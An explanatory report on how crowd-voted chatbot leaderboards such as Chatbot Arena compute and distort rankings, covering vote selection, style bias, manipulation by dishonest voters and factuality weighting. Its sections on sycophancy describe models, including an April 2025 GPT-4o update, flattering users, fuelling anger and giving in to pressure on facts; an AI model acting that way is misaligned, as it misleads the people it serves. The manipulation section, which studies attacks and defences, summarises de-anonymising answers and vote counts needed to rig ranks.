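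Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. It failed most clearly for closely related models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 untied battles against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against the same other models implied only 60.3%. Votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive, in log-odds, as the formula predicted. One likely explanation is that near-copies share most of their features, so users judge them on the few that differ, whereas choices between unrelated models depend more on taste.

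This matters to a company comparing its new version with the old one, because the ratings will tend to understate the difference. The effect on the leaderboard as a whole is very small. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for family relationships, models moved by an average of 2.2 points and at most by 8, and the order stayed almost the same. They also tried methods that allow for circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but these predicted new votes hardly any better. A single scale therefore seems to be a good approximation for ranking.

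### Retired models and changing questions

Arena stops showing some models, for instance when a company withdraws one or replaces it with a newer version. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models by spring 2025, although its official list of retired models had only 47. Arena had retired 88% of models whose trained parameters anyone can download and 89% of fully open-source ones, compared with 80% of proprietary models, a modest difference. Arena now keeps a public list of retirements.

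A retired model's old votes stay in the calculation, but users' prompts change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The rating of a model retired in 2023 is therefore based on a larger share of English prompts than the ratings of later models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated the effect of removing a model from a leaderboard, using four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D in 90% of battles on the first task and 20% on the second. The first 1,000 battles were mostly on the first task, and the next 1,000 were mostly on the second. When D was removed halfway through, the models finished in a different order than when all four continued, because D missed battles it would have won and B's rating still reflected its early wins.

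The comparisons must also form a connected network. If the models split into two groups that have never been compared with each other, the votes can't be used to rate one group against the other. The formula also fails if one group has won every battle against the other, because it would put the gap between them at infinity. In a second simulation, with seven models whose true strengths were known, ratings from a dense network of battles put the models in the correct order, while ratings from a sparse network misplaced four of them.

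Both simulations show that retirement could distort the rankings, but they don't show how much it has done so. Their win rates and pairings were invented, and a model on Arena normally meets many opponents before it retires, which helps link old models to new ones. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, came closer to measuring the actual effect. They deleted whole models from real datasets and found that removing an influential one could reorder many of the others. But they deleted all of the model's battles, whereas Arena keeps a retired model's past battles. Changes in the questions users ask seem the more serious concern, because reweighting the pairs of models cannot show how a retired model would have answered this year's prompts.

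### How a few votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues found that deleting two specific votes from a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 human votes, or about 0.003%, was enough to change the leader. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 moved ahead of the January 2024 version.

In both deleted votes, the November version lost unexpectedly to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Unexpected results move a rating more than expected ones, so if a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss moves its rating about 19 times as far as a win. Even so, for a model with 5,000 fairly even battles, deleting such a loss raises the rating by only about an eighth of a point, while its confidence interval extends about 10 points either way. Two votes could change the leader only because the top two models were almost tied.

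The same search gave very different results elsewhere:

| Source of results | Deletions needed to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

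MT-Bench uses 80 prepared questions and expert judges. Huang and colleagues suggest that better questions and more careful judges made its ranking more stable. It also compared only six models, so the top ones were probably further apart. The basketball figure shows that a ranking of many close competitors can depend on a handful of results even when each result comes from a game's score rather than someone's opinion.

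These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the most damaging votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that deleting or altering votes at random barely changed the overall order. Moving the lower-ranked model's whole confidence interval above its rival's took 13 times as many changes on average as reversing their raw ranks, though in several datasets changing less than 5% of the votes was still enough. A narrow lead in raw rank therefore deserves little trust, but it is considerably safer if the two models' confidence intervals don't overlap. Neither study suggests that a large gap, such as the one between a current leader and a model from 2023, depends on a few votes.

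### What outsiders can recompute

Arena, unlike ResearchGate, has published its formula. In December 2025, LMArena released Arena-Rank, which it described as the code behind all its leaderboards. With a few lines of code, anyone can use it to compute ratings and confidence intervals from a public set of about 140,000 conversations and votes from 2025. Arena has also released a log of 1.8 million votes that ends in August 2024. Outsiders can use these data to check the arithmetic, count ties differently or test the assumptions. Bakshi, Huang, Oyarhoseini and their colleagues all used data that Arena had made public to find weaknesses in the ratings.

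Arena says that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data". That is true of the method but not of the current table, because Arena releases only a fraction of its votes. In April 2026 it published the full history of its leaderboards, which makes it easy to follow a model's score over time, but this dataset contains only the scores, not the votes behind them.

Outsiders also cannot fully check which votes Arena leaves out. Before the results reach Arena-Rank, other software removes duplicates, votes from users with abnormal voting patterns and battles in which a response revealed which model wrote it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that the public datasets also omit battles with private models, and its researchers had to collect battles from the live site to estimate how often each company's models appeared. In July 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of Claude Fable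 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog records the decision but gives no reason, and outsiders without the earlier votes cannot work out how much it changed the scores.

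## Who votes, on what questions, and with how much care

A rating can be calculated correctly from the votes and still reflect only the preferences of the people who voted. ResearchGate scored its own users, so scientists who stayed away missed out on points. On Arena, users vote and models receive the ratings, so self-selection affects whose tastes the ratings reflect. If someone never visits, the models they would have preferred miss out on that person's votes.

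### The people who come

In *$100M in eight months* (June 2026), Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, compared voting on the site to democracy, where "participation is critical". But Arena is open to anyone and has no register of voters, which election officials can use to work out which groups didn't vote. Angelopoulos counted 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. This ratio does not show how often people skip a vote in a battle, because many conversations are with a single model and have no vote.

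Many of Arena's users are also new. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a piece of investment research, reports that Arena had more than 5 million monthly users across 150 countries by 2025, up from 800,000 a year earlier. According to Sacra, monthly visitors then doubled to 10 million between January and June 2026. Outside researchers have mostly studied votes from 2023 to 2025, which came from a much smaller and possibly different group of people.

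Descriptions of the voters are vague. In *LMArena*, Zhang (2025) lists researchers, students, software developers and machine-learning engineers, but doesn't give the share of each. Willison calls the voters "a large community of model enthusiasts". Prompts are a little better documented. By January 2025, more than two-fifths were in languages other than English.

These people probably differ from other users of chat models. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, identify free, easy access to many models as the site's main attraction. That appeals to people who like trying new models or don't want to pay for a subscription. People have little reason to visit if their employer supplies a chat model or they are happy with the app on their phone.

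Occupation seems to affect both what people ask and how they vote. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Scale Labs analysed more than 580,000 prompts and 100,000 battles from Showdown, a rival comparison service. People in science and engineering mainly wanted problems solved, while lawyers mostly wanted help drafting and revising text. Lawyers and medical professionals also asked a much higher share of difficult questions in their own fields than non-experts did. Scale Labs found that profession affected which models people preferred, even after accounting for topic. A crowd with many programmers and few nurses could therefore produce a different ranking from a crowd with the opposite mix, even if everyone voted carefully.

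### The questions they ask

About 75% of each day's prompts were new in December 2024, according to Zhang. This is an advantage over a fixed test, because a company cannot train its model on questions that nobody has asked yet. But a new question may still be too easy to separate two good models. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) scored a million prompts by the number of difficulty criteria they met. Only about 20% met six or more, and these became the basis of a separate table.

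Arena added a stricter category, Expert, in November 2025. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* describes it as containing only the hardest prompts from expert users, and recommends it for telling the leading models apart. According to Local AI Master, a third-party guide, the category makes up 5.5% of prompts. If that is right, expert questions have little influence on the overall table. Arena also publishes rankings for particular occupations. These depend on a prompt's subject, so a law student's homework could count alongside a solicitor's question.

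*Leaderboard Hacking* gives an indication of how far a different mix of questions could change the ranking, although it is a study of manipulation. It took about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models and, for each model, added up to 10,000 copies of real battles in the language where that model ranked highest. The added votes were genuine preferences, but some models rose by as many as 15 places. Reka Core, for example, went from 33rd to 18th with extra battles in Hungarian.

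The language results probably overstate the effect. A language needed only 20 battles to qualify, and copying a few battles hundreds of times also copies any luck in their results. The researchers found a similar rise, of up to 14 places, when they grouped prompts by whether they involved complexity, creativity, specialist knowledge or mathematics. Those groups are probably much larger, so this is better evidence that a model's rank depends on the questions people happen to ask. Even so, few natural changes in Arena's audience would be as lopsided as adding 10% more votes from a model's best category.

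### A balanced panel

A leaderboard can recruit voters instead of relying on an open website. Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for research, does this for its HUMAINE leaderboard. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe how it compared 28 models using 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain. The researchers recruited similar numbers from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and paid £9 an hour.

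Participants chose their own topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models, at least three times. They then picked a winner overall and on four narrower questions, such as communication style and reasoning. The researchers gave each model a general strength, as in the Bradley–Terry model, plus adjustments for how each age, ethnic and political group differed from the average. In the final score, they weighted each adjustment by the group's share of the census population. If young people made up half the panel but a quarter of the population, their adjustment would get a weight of one quarter.

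Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second and tenth in the same age groups. Some of this variation must be chance, since many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the groups had roughly similar numbers of comparisons, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why age mattered about twice as much as politics or ethnicity.

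Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with HUMAINE's balanced panel, where it had a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. It also led the 2025 Arena votes in LMArena's example for Arena-Rank, which did not come from a balanced panel. An unrepresentative crowd may therefore be good enough to identify a model that most people like, but less reliable for ranking the models behind it.

Results also depended on the question. Grok 3 ranked second for reasoning and performing the task but eighth for communication style. Participants called a tie in 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely let people see a difference in safety. A single overall vote, such as Arena's, can't show which of these qualities a voter had in mind.

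A paid panel is also self-selected, because its members signed up to take part in online studies, and census weights cannot correct for traits the researchers did not measure, including education and income. The panel covered two countries, and only 2.4% of conversations asked for technical help, so it provides little evidence about programmers or people in most of Arena's 150 countries. Prolific also sells recruitment, so it has a commercial interest in finding that recruited panels matter. HUMAINE's design is still better than Arena's for learning what the American and British public prefer in everyday conversation.

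### Battles inside ordinary chats

Some of Arena's votes now come from people who did not ask for a comparison. In a direct chat, a user talks to one model, but since March 2026 Arena has turned 10% of these chats into battles. It began counting the resulting votes on 12 May and said it would gradually add the earlier ones, going back to March. It warned that scores might shift slightly.

This change probably makes the voters a little more like ordinary users, because they came to get something done with a single model. Arena found that these battles came with earlier conversation and tended to involve longer and harder prompts, more coding and more detailed instructions. The extra votes therefore make the ratings more precise but also change what they measure.

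Arena fits one term for each of the two biases in these votes, towards the answer on the left and towards the company whose model wrote the earlier replies. It has not published the sizes of the terms or the full equation, but a simple version would be:

P(left wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_left − R_right + b + c) / 400))

R_left and R_right are the two models' ratings. The term b is the advantage of being on the left in a direct-chat battle. The term c is the advantage of coming from the same company as the earlier replies. The term c counts in favour of the left model if only that model is from the same company, counts against it if only the right model is, and is zero otherwise.

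Suppose models of equal strength meet in many direct chats and the one on the left wins 53% of the time. Solving the formula with c at zero gives b = 400 × log₁₀(53/47), or about 21 points. With b at 21, the left model's predicted win rate in these battles is 53%, so winning at that rate no longer raises its rating. The fit can separate b from the models' strengths because the same models appear on both sides. If Arena assigns sides at random, models also get the left-hand advantage fairly equally, so even without a correction it would mostly have blurred the differences between them.

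The company bias is more serious because it does not even out. For example, a model might win 55% of battles against equally strong models when its own company supplied the earlier turns, and 50% otherwise. If 40% of its battles give it this advantage and none favour the opponent, it wins 52% overall and looks 14 points stronger than it is. Setting c to about 35 points accounts for the 55% win rate, so the extra wins do not raise the rating. A company whose models people often choose for direct chats would gain most if Arena left this term out.

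A single term shared by all companies can remove only the average effect, so if users are especially attached to one company's style, part of that advantage will remain in its models' ratings. The correction may also remove some real preference. People who open a chat with a Google model may do so because they like how Google's models write, and their later votes for other Google models could express the same taste. Arena treats the whole advantage as bias, which is sensible for a general ranking but less so for predicting what those users would choose.

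Votes from direct chats can also make the gap between two models look wider. Arena discards direct-chat battles in which the user skips the vote, so every vote it keeps from them has a winner. Suppose 40% of people prefer model A, 30% prefer B and 30% can't decide. In an ordinary battle, counting each tie as half a win gives A a 55% win rate and a lead of 35 rating points. Without the undecided people, A still ranks first, but it wins 57% and appears to lead by 50 points.

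### Careless votes and honest disagreement

Arena gives visitors free access to models but no particular reason to vote carefully. Zhao and colleagues simulated random voting by taking a public set of 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models, replacing a share of the votes with random ones, and tracking the effect on three models.

| Share of random votes | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
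| None | 21st | 39th | 36th |
| 1% | 21st | 39th | 38th |
| 5% | 20th | 41st | 38th |
| 10% | 21st | 34th | 41st |

Random votes pull every result towards an even split, without favouring any particular model. If a tenth of votes are coin tosses, a model that should win 64% of its battles wins about 62.6%, and a 100-point lead shrinks to about 90. That alone would leave the order almost unchanged. The five-place moves in the table, one up and one down, look more like luck among closely ranked models. All three models together appeared in less than 10% of the battles. More votes would reduce errors due to luck, but not errors due to a habit careless users might share, such as always choosing the longer answer.

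Nobody knows what share of Arena's votes are careless. Zhao and colleagues found no studies of how its average user behaves. HUMAINE used a small AI model to detect one-word messages and other signs of low effort, and removed people after three warnings, which affected less than 1.6% of participants. This figure is only a rough guide to Arena, because HUMAINE's participants were paid and received warnings, and the checks assessed their messages more than their judgement.

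Careless votes are hard to remove because careful people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and could ask for clarification. They judged four pairs of models on five qualities, including organisation and reasoning. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

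This study was very small, but it shows why deleting votes that disagree with the majority could remove honest opinions. Zhao and colleagues think such disagreement is useful, since two models that serve people equally well should split the vote. They suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with other users' rankings, which should agree more than single votes do.

### Dishonest votes

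Someone who wants a particular model to win can do more damage with fewer votes, because dishonest votes all push in the same direction. When Zhao and colleagues let a dishonest voter control 10% of the votes in the same dataset, all three test models rose four to about ten places.

Arena keeps answers anonymous to prevent this, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study carried out with Arena's developers, found that software could recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. The researchers then simulated dishonest voting on a record of 1.7 million real votes. The last column of this table gives the dishonest votes as a percentage of the model's genuine ones.

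| Change in rank | Model's genuine votes | Dishonest votes needed | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 3.5% |
| 3rd to 2nd | 77,509 | 903 | 1.2% |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 6.6% |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 15.6% |

These numbers are tiny compared with the whole record, but a model's rating depends mostly on its own battles. The attacker's main difficulty is getting the target model to appear. Arena chose the models at random, so most battles did not include the target, and the rise from fifth to first took about 206,000 prompts.

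*Leaderboard Hacking*, which used a smaller dataset, reports that moving a model two or three places took just under 2% of about 100,000 votes, and that some models rose 20 places when dishonest votes reached 10%. These shares are larger than those in the table, but they are not directly comparable because the attacker voted on a random stream of battles, many of them between other models. The number of votes needed grew roughly in line with the size of the leaderboard, so Arena's main text leaderboard, with more than 5 million votes, is much harder to manipulate than its smaller specialist ones.

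A model with many rivals just above it was the easiest to promote, because a small gain in rating moved it past several of them. An attack can therefore look more powerful when measured by rank than by rating. An attacker who could alter recorded votes would need even fewer, since Oyarhoseini and colleagues had to reverse only three to change the leader.

All these results come from simulations. In January 2025, Arena said it did not know of any attempt to manipulate its leaderboard, though a successful attempt might have gone unnoticed.

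#### What defences can do

By late 2024, Arena was using bot detection, daily limits on votes from each internet address and checks for unusual voting patterns. But in October 2024, Zhao and colleagues sent 100 automated queries to the live site and got past its bot checks. They cast only tie votes to avoid distorting the results.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* tested ways to catch dishonest voters by comparing their choices with those of ordinary users. This worked against a crude attacker, but a more careful one could avoid detection. Publishing slightly inaccurate ratings made careful attackers easier to catch, but it also made the table less accurate for everyone else. The researchers estimated that an attack would cost only about $440 with no defences. They considered requiring users to log in the most effective way to raise that cost,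 since each account would need its own e-mail address or phone number. Even with logins, a rich attacker could hire many real people to vote. Logins might also change how honest visitors use the site, or which of them stay, which would bring back the problem of self-selection.

*Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proposes publishing how many bad votes each comparison could withstand. Suppose model A has beaten model B in 600 of 1,000 battles. If 200 of A's wins were forged, the genuine result would be a 400–400 draw, so A's lead can survive nearly 200 forged votes. It can survive only about half as many altered votes, because changing 100 losses into wins turns a 500–500 draw into 600–400. The published number is somewhat lower than these limits to allow for chance.

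The ordinary confidence intervals on a leaderboard give no such protection. Khosravi and Huo replayed real Arena votes and added forged votes for a slightly weaker model. A standard 95% interval, recalculated as votes arrived, wrongly indicated that this model was better in 40% of replays after 100 forged votes and in nearly all of them after 400. With their method, the error rate stayed at about 1%.

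They applied the method to 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 and found that clear leads could withstand about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes between the two models. The lead in the closest of the four pairs they followed could withstand about 200. When they tested every pair at once, as a reader of the whole table does, they could not certify which of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models at the time, ranked higher.

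## What makes a voter prefer one answer

Even honest, careful voters can choose the worse answer. They might prefer it because it is longer and better laid out, it agrees with them, or they can't tell that part of it is false. Researchers have tried, with varying success, to measure how much each of these adds to an answer's appeal.

### Length and formatting

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena with much larger models, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many of their users expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tested whether presentation explained these results. It introduced style control, which removes the estimated effect of length and formatting from the ratings.

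For each battle, LMSYS counted the tokens (words or parts of words) in both answers, along with the headings, lists and bold passages. It turned each pair of counts into a relative difference:

(count for A − count for B) / (count for A + count for B)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS then put the four differences on a common scale and added them to the Bradley–Terry formula:

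log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + (c₁ × length) + (c₂ × lists) + (c₃ × headings) + (c₄ × bold)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing. The coefficients, c₁ to c₄, give the effect of each kind of difference, and the fit estimates them together with the models' strengths. It can separate the effect of length from a model's strength because every model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others. If models win more often when their answer is longer, the extra wins increase the estimated effect of length.

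Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the coefficients are scaled by standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of battles between equally strong models. This is the same advantage as a 43-point lead in rating, while a one-standard-deviation difference in lists is equivalent to about 5 points. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

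The adjustment changed some ranks a great deal:

| Model | Rank on all prompts | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The leader kept its place after the adjustment for length and formatting, so its position did not depend on either. The two "mini" models fell furthest, which suggests that presentation had been making up for weaker content. But at least five models shared sixth place before the adjustment, so a modest change in rating could move one of them several places.

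Voters on Showdown, Scale AI's rival service, also tended to prefer longer answers. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of comparisons, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These raw figures overstate the effect of length if the better models also write longer answers. Scale AI's own version of style control lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth.

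Two other findings from Showdown are harder to explain by answer quality. OpenAI's software often delivered o3's answers as plain text, and adjusting for formatting alone raised the model from ninth to fifth. Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI guessed that users took the wait as a sign of deeper thought, but warned that an unmeasured factor might explain the pattern.

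The same warning applies to style control in general, because it relies on observational votes rather than an experiment. LMSYS gives the example of a model that works through a reasoning problem step by step. Its answer is longer and also more likely to be right, so the length coefficient includes some of the effect of correctness, and adjusting for length then penalises the model partly for being right. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials to separate the effects of length and correctness.

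#### Tone

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to the adjustment. An AI model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of battles and negative ones in 78%. Neutral answers usually lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them slightly more than half the time, which LMArena thought was because some users ask a model to insult them for fun. Emojis had almost no effect.

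These win rates probably exaggerate the effect of tone. LMArena had noticed that newer models were more expressive, and newer models also tend to be better. In one of its examples of a negative answer, the model scolds the user for mentioning that Sally is a girl, then calculates that she has seven sisters when the puzzle implies she has one, so the answer deserved to lose regardless of tone. In the full fit, which accounts for each model's strength, all the tone coefficients were smaller than 0.05, compared with 0.24 for length. Adjusting for tone as well as style still lowered Grok 3 and a version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned to please voters, and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

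#### Whether to adjust for style

Style control began as an option and had apparently become the default by August 2025. That month, Arena removed it from the search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there, which implies that other leaderboards were already using it. According to LLM Reference, the text leaderboard used it by default in October 2026.

Arena wrote in July 2026 that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do" because communicating well is essential in chat. A recipe in numbered steps, for example, is easier to cook from than the same recipe in one paragraph, so a cook has a good reason to vote for it. Style control removes the average benefit of length and formatting, whether they helped the reader or padded the answer. The ratings without style control are therefore the better guide to which model people enjoy reading, while the ratings with it are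 probably closer to capability.

The more serious worry, as Arena acknowledged, is that an attractive answer may conceal errors. Counting words and headings cannot detect that.

### Agreement and flattery

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters people or agrees with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how users respond to sycophancy in three preregistered experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. Participants received a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of someone's behaviour in a personal conflict.

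In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in disputes from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chat model for eight turns. Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. On a seven-point scale, the differences were 0.64 and 0.90 points in the imagined disputes and 0.46 in the live conversations. Participants also trusted the endorsing model more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

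Ratings in the live experiment had an estimated spread of about 1.4 points, based on its confidence interval. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random rating of the endorsing model would be higher than a random rating of the other model about 59% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of roughly 64 points on Arena. The conversion is rough because Arena's voters see two answers side by side, while these participants saw one. The estimate also applies only to conversations in which the user has something to be praised or blamed for, which excludes many requests for code or facts.

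After the live conversations, participants with the endorsing model were also more convinced that they had been right, by about a point on the seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends. In the imagined disputes, participants gave higher marks to the reply that contradicted the forum's verdict. That verdict is a matter of opinion, but participants were still favouring advice that most outsiders would have called bad.

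One of the experiments also varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Endorsement had a significant effect on quality ratings, but warmth did not. Adjusting for tone, as LMArena does, would therefore probably preserve most of the advantage of flattery.

Every reply in Cheng and colleagues' study either endorsed or disapproved, so they could not tell whether people were rewarding flattery or punishing criticism. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, added an ordinary assistant for comparison. They used four versions of GPT-5.4 mini: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy above agreement while remaining respectful, one told to be mildly sycophantic, and one told to be strongly sycophantic.

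Naveed and Fain first tested the four versions on factual questions, with a simulated user who kept arguing for a wrong answer. They then asked 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. Participants rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale. The last column shows how many points lower they rated the accuracy-first version than each of the others, after statistical adjustment.

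| Version | Correct after repeated pressure | Accuracy-first version's shortfall in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.52 |

All four versions did about equally well on a general knowledge test without pressure, so the instructions changed how readily the model gave in to pressure, not its knowledge. Participants also found the accuracy-first version less respectful than the others. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time in other tests. Users seemed to penalise a model for being less agreeable than usual but not to reward it for being more agreeable.

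Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but satisfaction in discussions of opinion, which had no correct answer, so the experiment does not show that people preferred wrong answers. Their instructions changed the model's manner as well as its willingness to disagree, so participants may have disliked how it disagreed. In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions of the model for feedback on e-mails they had written. The quality of the final e-mails did not differ detectably between versions, which suggests that an agreeable assistant does little harm on an easy task.

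Other research suggests that too much flattery can put users off. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose as replies moved from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell when the replies became openly sycophantic. Some participants in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) became suspicious of a model that kept agreeing with them, and ten complained that it gave them no substantial arguments. Others took its agreement as a sign that their own arguments were good.

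These results suggest that the most appealing model is moderately agreeable. Since most chat models already behave that way, flattery may explain little of the difference between two leading models. Flattery would matter more for a model that plainly corrects users' mistakes, because that model could lose votes for giving good answers.

#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how user approval misled it about one of its models. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

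OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem partly to users' ratings. During training, OpenAI scores a model's trial answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the thumbs ratings had probably made matters worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

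Before the release, OpenAI had let a small number of users try the updated model, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, how much people use the model, and which of two answers they prefer side by side. Its standard tests also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

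The episode is good evidence about leaderboards because side-by-side preferences, the same kind of evidence as Arena's votes, helped persuade OpenAI to release a model that it withdrew within days. OpenAI's account gives no figures, so it does not show how strongly users had preferred the update. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", a category that includes Arena's votes, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

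### Whether voters notice false claims

In July 2026, Arena published a study of how often models' claims are true, along with an optional version of its text and search leaderboards that takes the results into account. It checked more than 2 million claims from a random sample of about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles.

Software first split each answer into separate claims and kept those that were objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. It would keep a claim that the American president is 82 years old, but not one that he is doing a good job. It also skipped details of invented characters in a story. AI agents then searched for evidence and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Arena adjusted these probabilities using claims it had already verified, so that about 80% of the claims rated 80% likely should be true.

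| | Text | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | over 1.3 million | over 700,000 |
| Battles with a checkable claim in at least one answer | 76% | 88% |
| Average claims per answer | 5 | nearly 10 |
| Share of claims that were true | 87% | 89% |

At these rates, a typical text answer contains about 0.65 false claims. Arena describes its checking as "very pedantic", so some of these will be trivial.

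#### Combining truth with votes

Arena turns the checked claims into the result of a second, imaginary battle over accuracy. If both answers contain claims, it averages the probabilities for each answer and converts the difference into a score between 0 and 1:

factuality result for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(p_A − p_B) / T))

p_A and p_B are the average probabilities that the claims in each answer are true. The constant T controls how much a given difference between them affects the result, and Arena sets it so that these results vary about as much as human votes do. If T were 0.1, an answer with an average of 0.95 would score 0.73 against one with 0.85.

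When only one answer contains claims, it ties if they are mostly true and loses if they are mostly false. Arena excludes battles in which neither answer makes a checkable claim, though the human votes in those battles still count.

A single fit then finds the ratings that best explain both kinds of result. Bradley–Terry ratings normally minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the ratings predict the votes. The composite version minimises a weighted sum:

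total loss = (1 − w) × loss on human votes + w × loss on factuality results

The formula also includes a small term that keeps the ratings from becoming extreme. The weight w is 0.25 by default. The ratings depend only on votes when w is 0 and only on factuality when w is 1.

Suppose there are only two models, A wins 60% of the votes, and its average factuality result against B is 0.40. Ignoring the small extra term, the best-fitting win rate for A is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40, or 55%, which cuts its lead from 70 points to 35. A would fall behind B if its factuality result were below 0.20, or below 0.44 if it had won only 52% of the votes.

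Arena says that the 25% weight makes it essentially impossible for an inaccurate model to top the table. The example suggests that this depends on how close the scores are. Models near the top are often almost tied, so a modest weakness in accuracy could move one out of first place. But a model with a large lead among voters could be considerably less accurate than its rivals and still rank first.

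#### What happened to the leading models

Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' scores for preference and factuality. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as factuality was given more weight. OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's Grok models gained or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell heavily, and most open-source models also lost points.

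Newer models were not always more factual. Google's Gemini 2.5 models were still its most factual, although it had released several generations since. Grok 4.1 was much less factual than Grok 4, and later versions recovered some of the loss. Scores from user votes rose over time for nearly every company, but only OpenAI's models also became steadily more factual.

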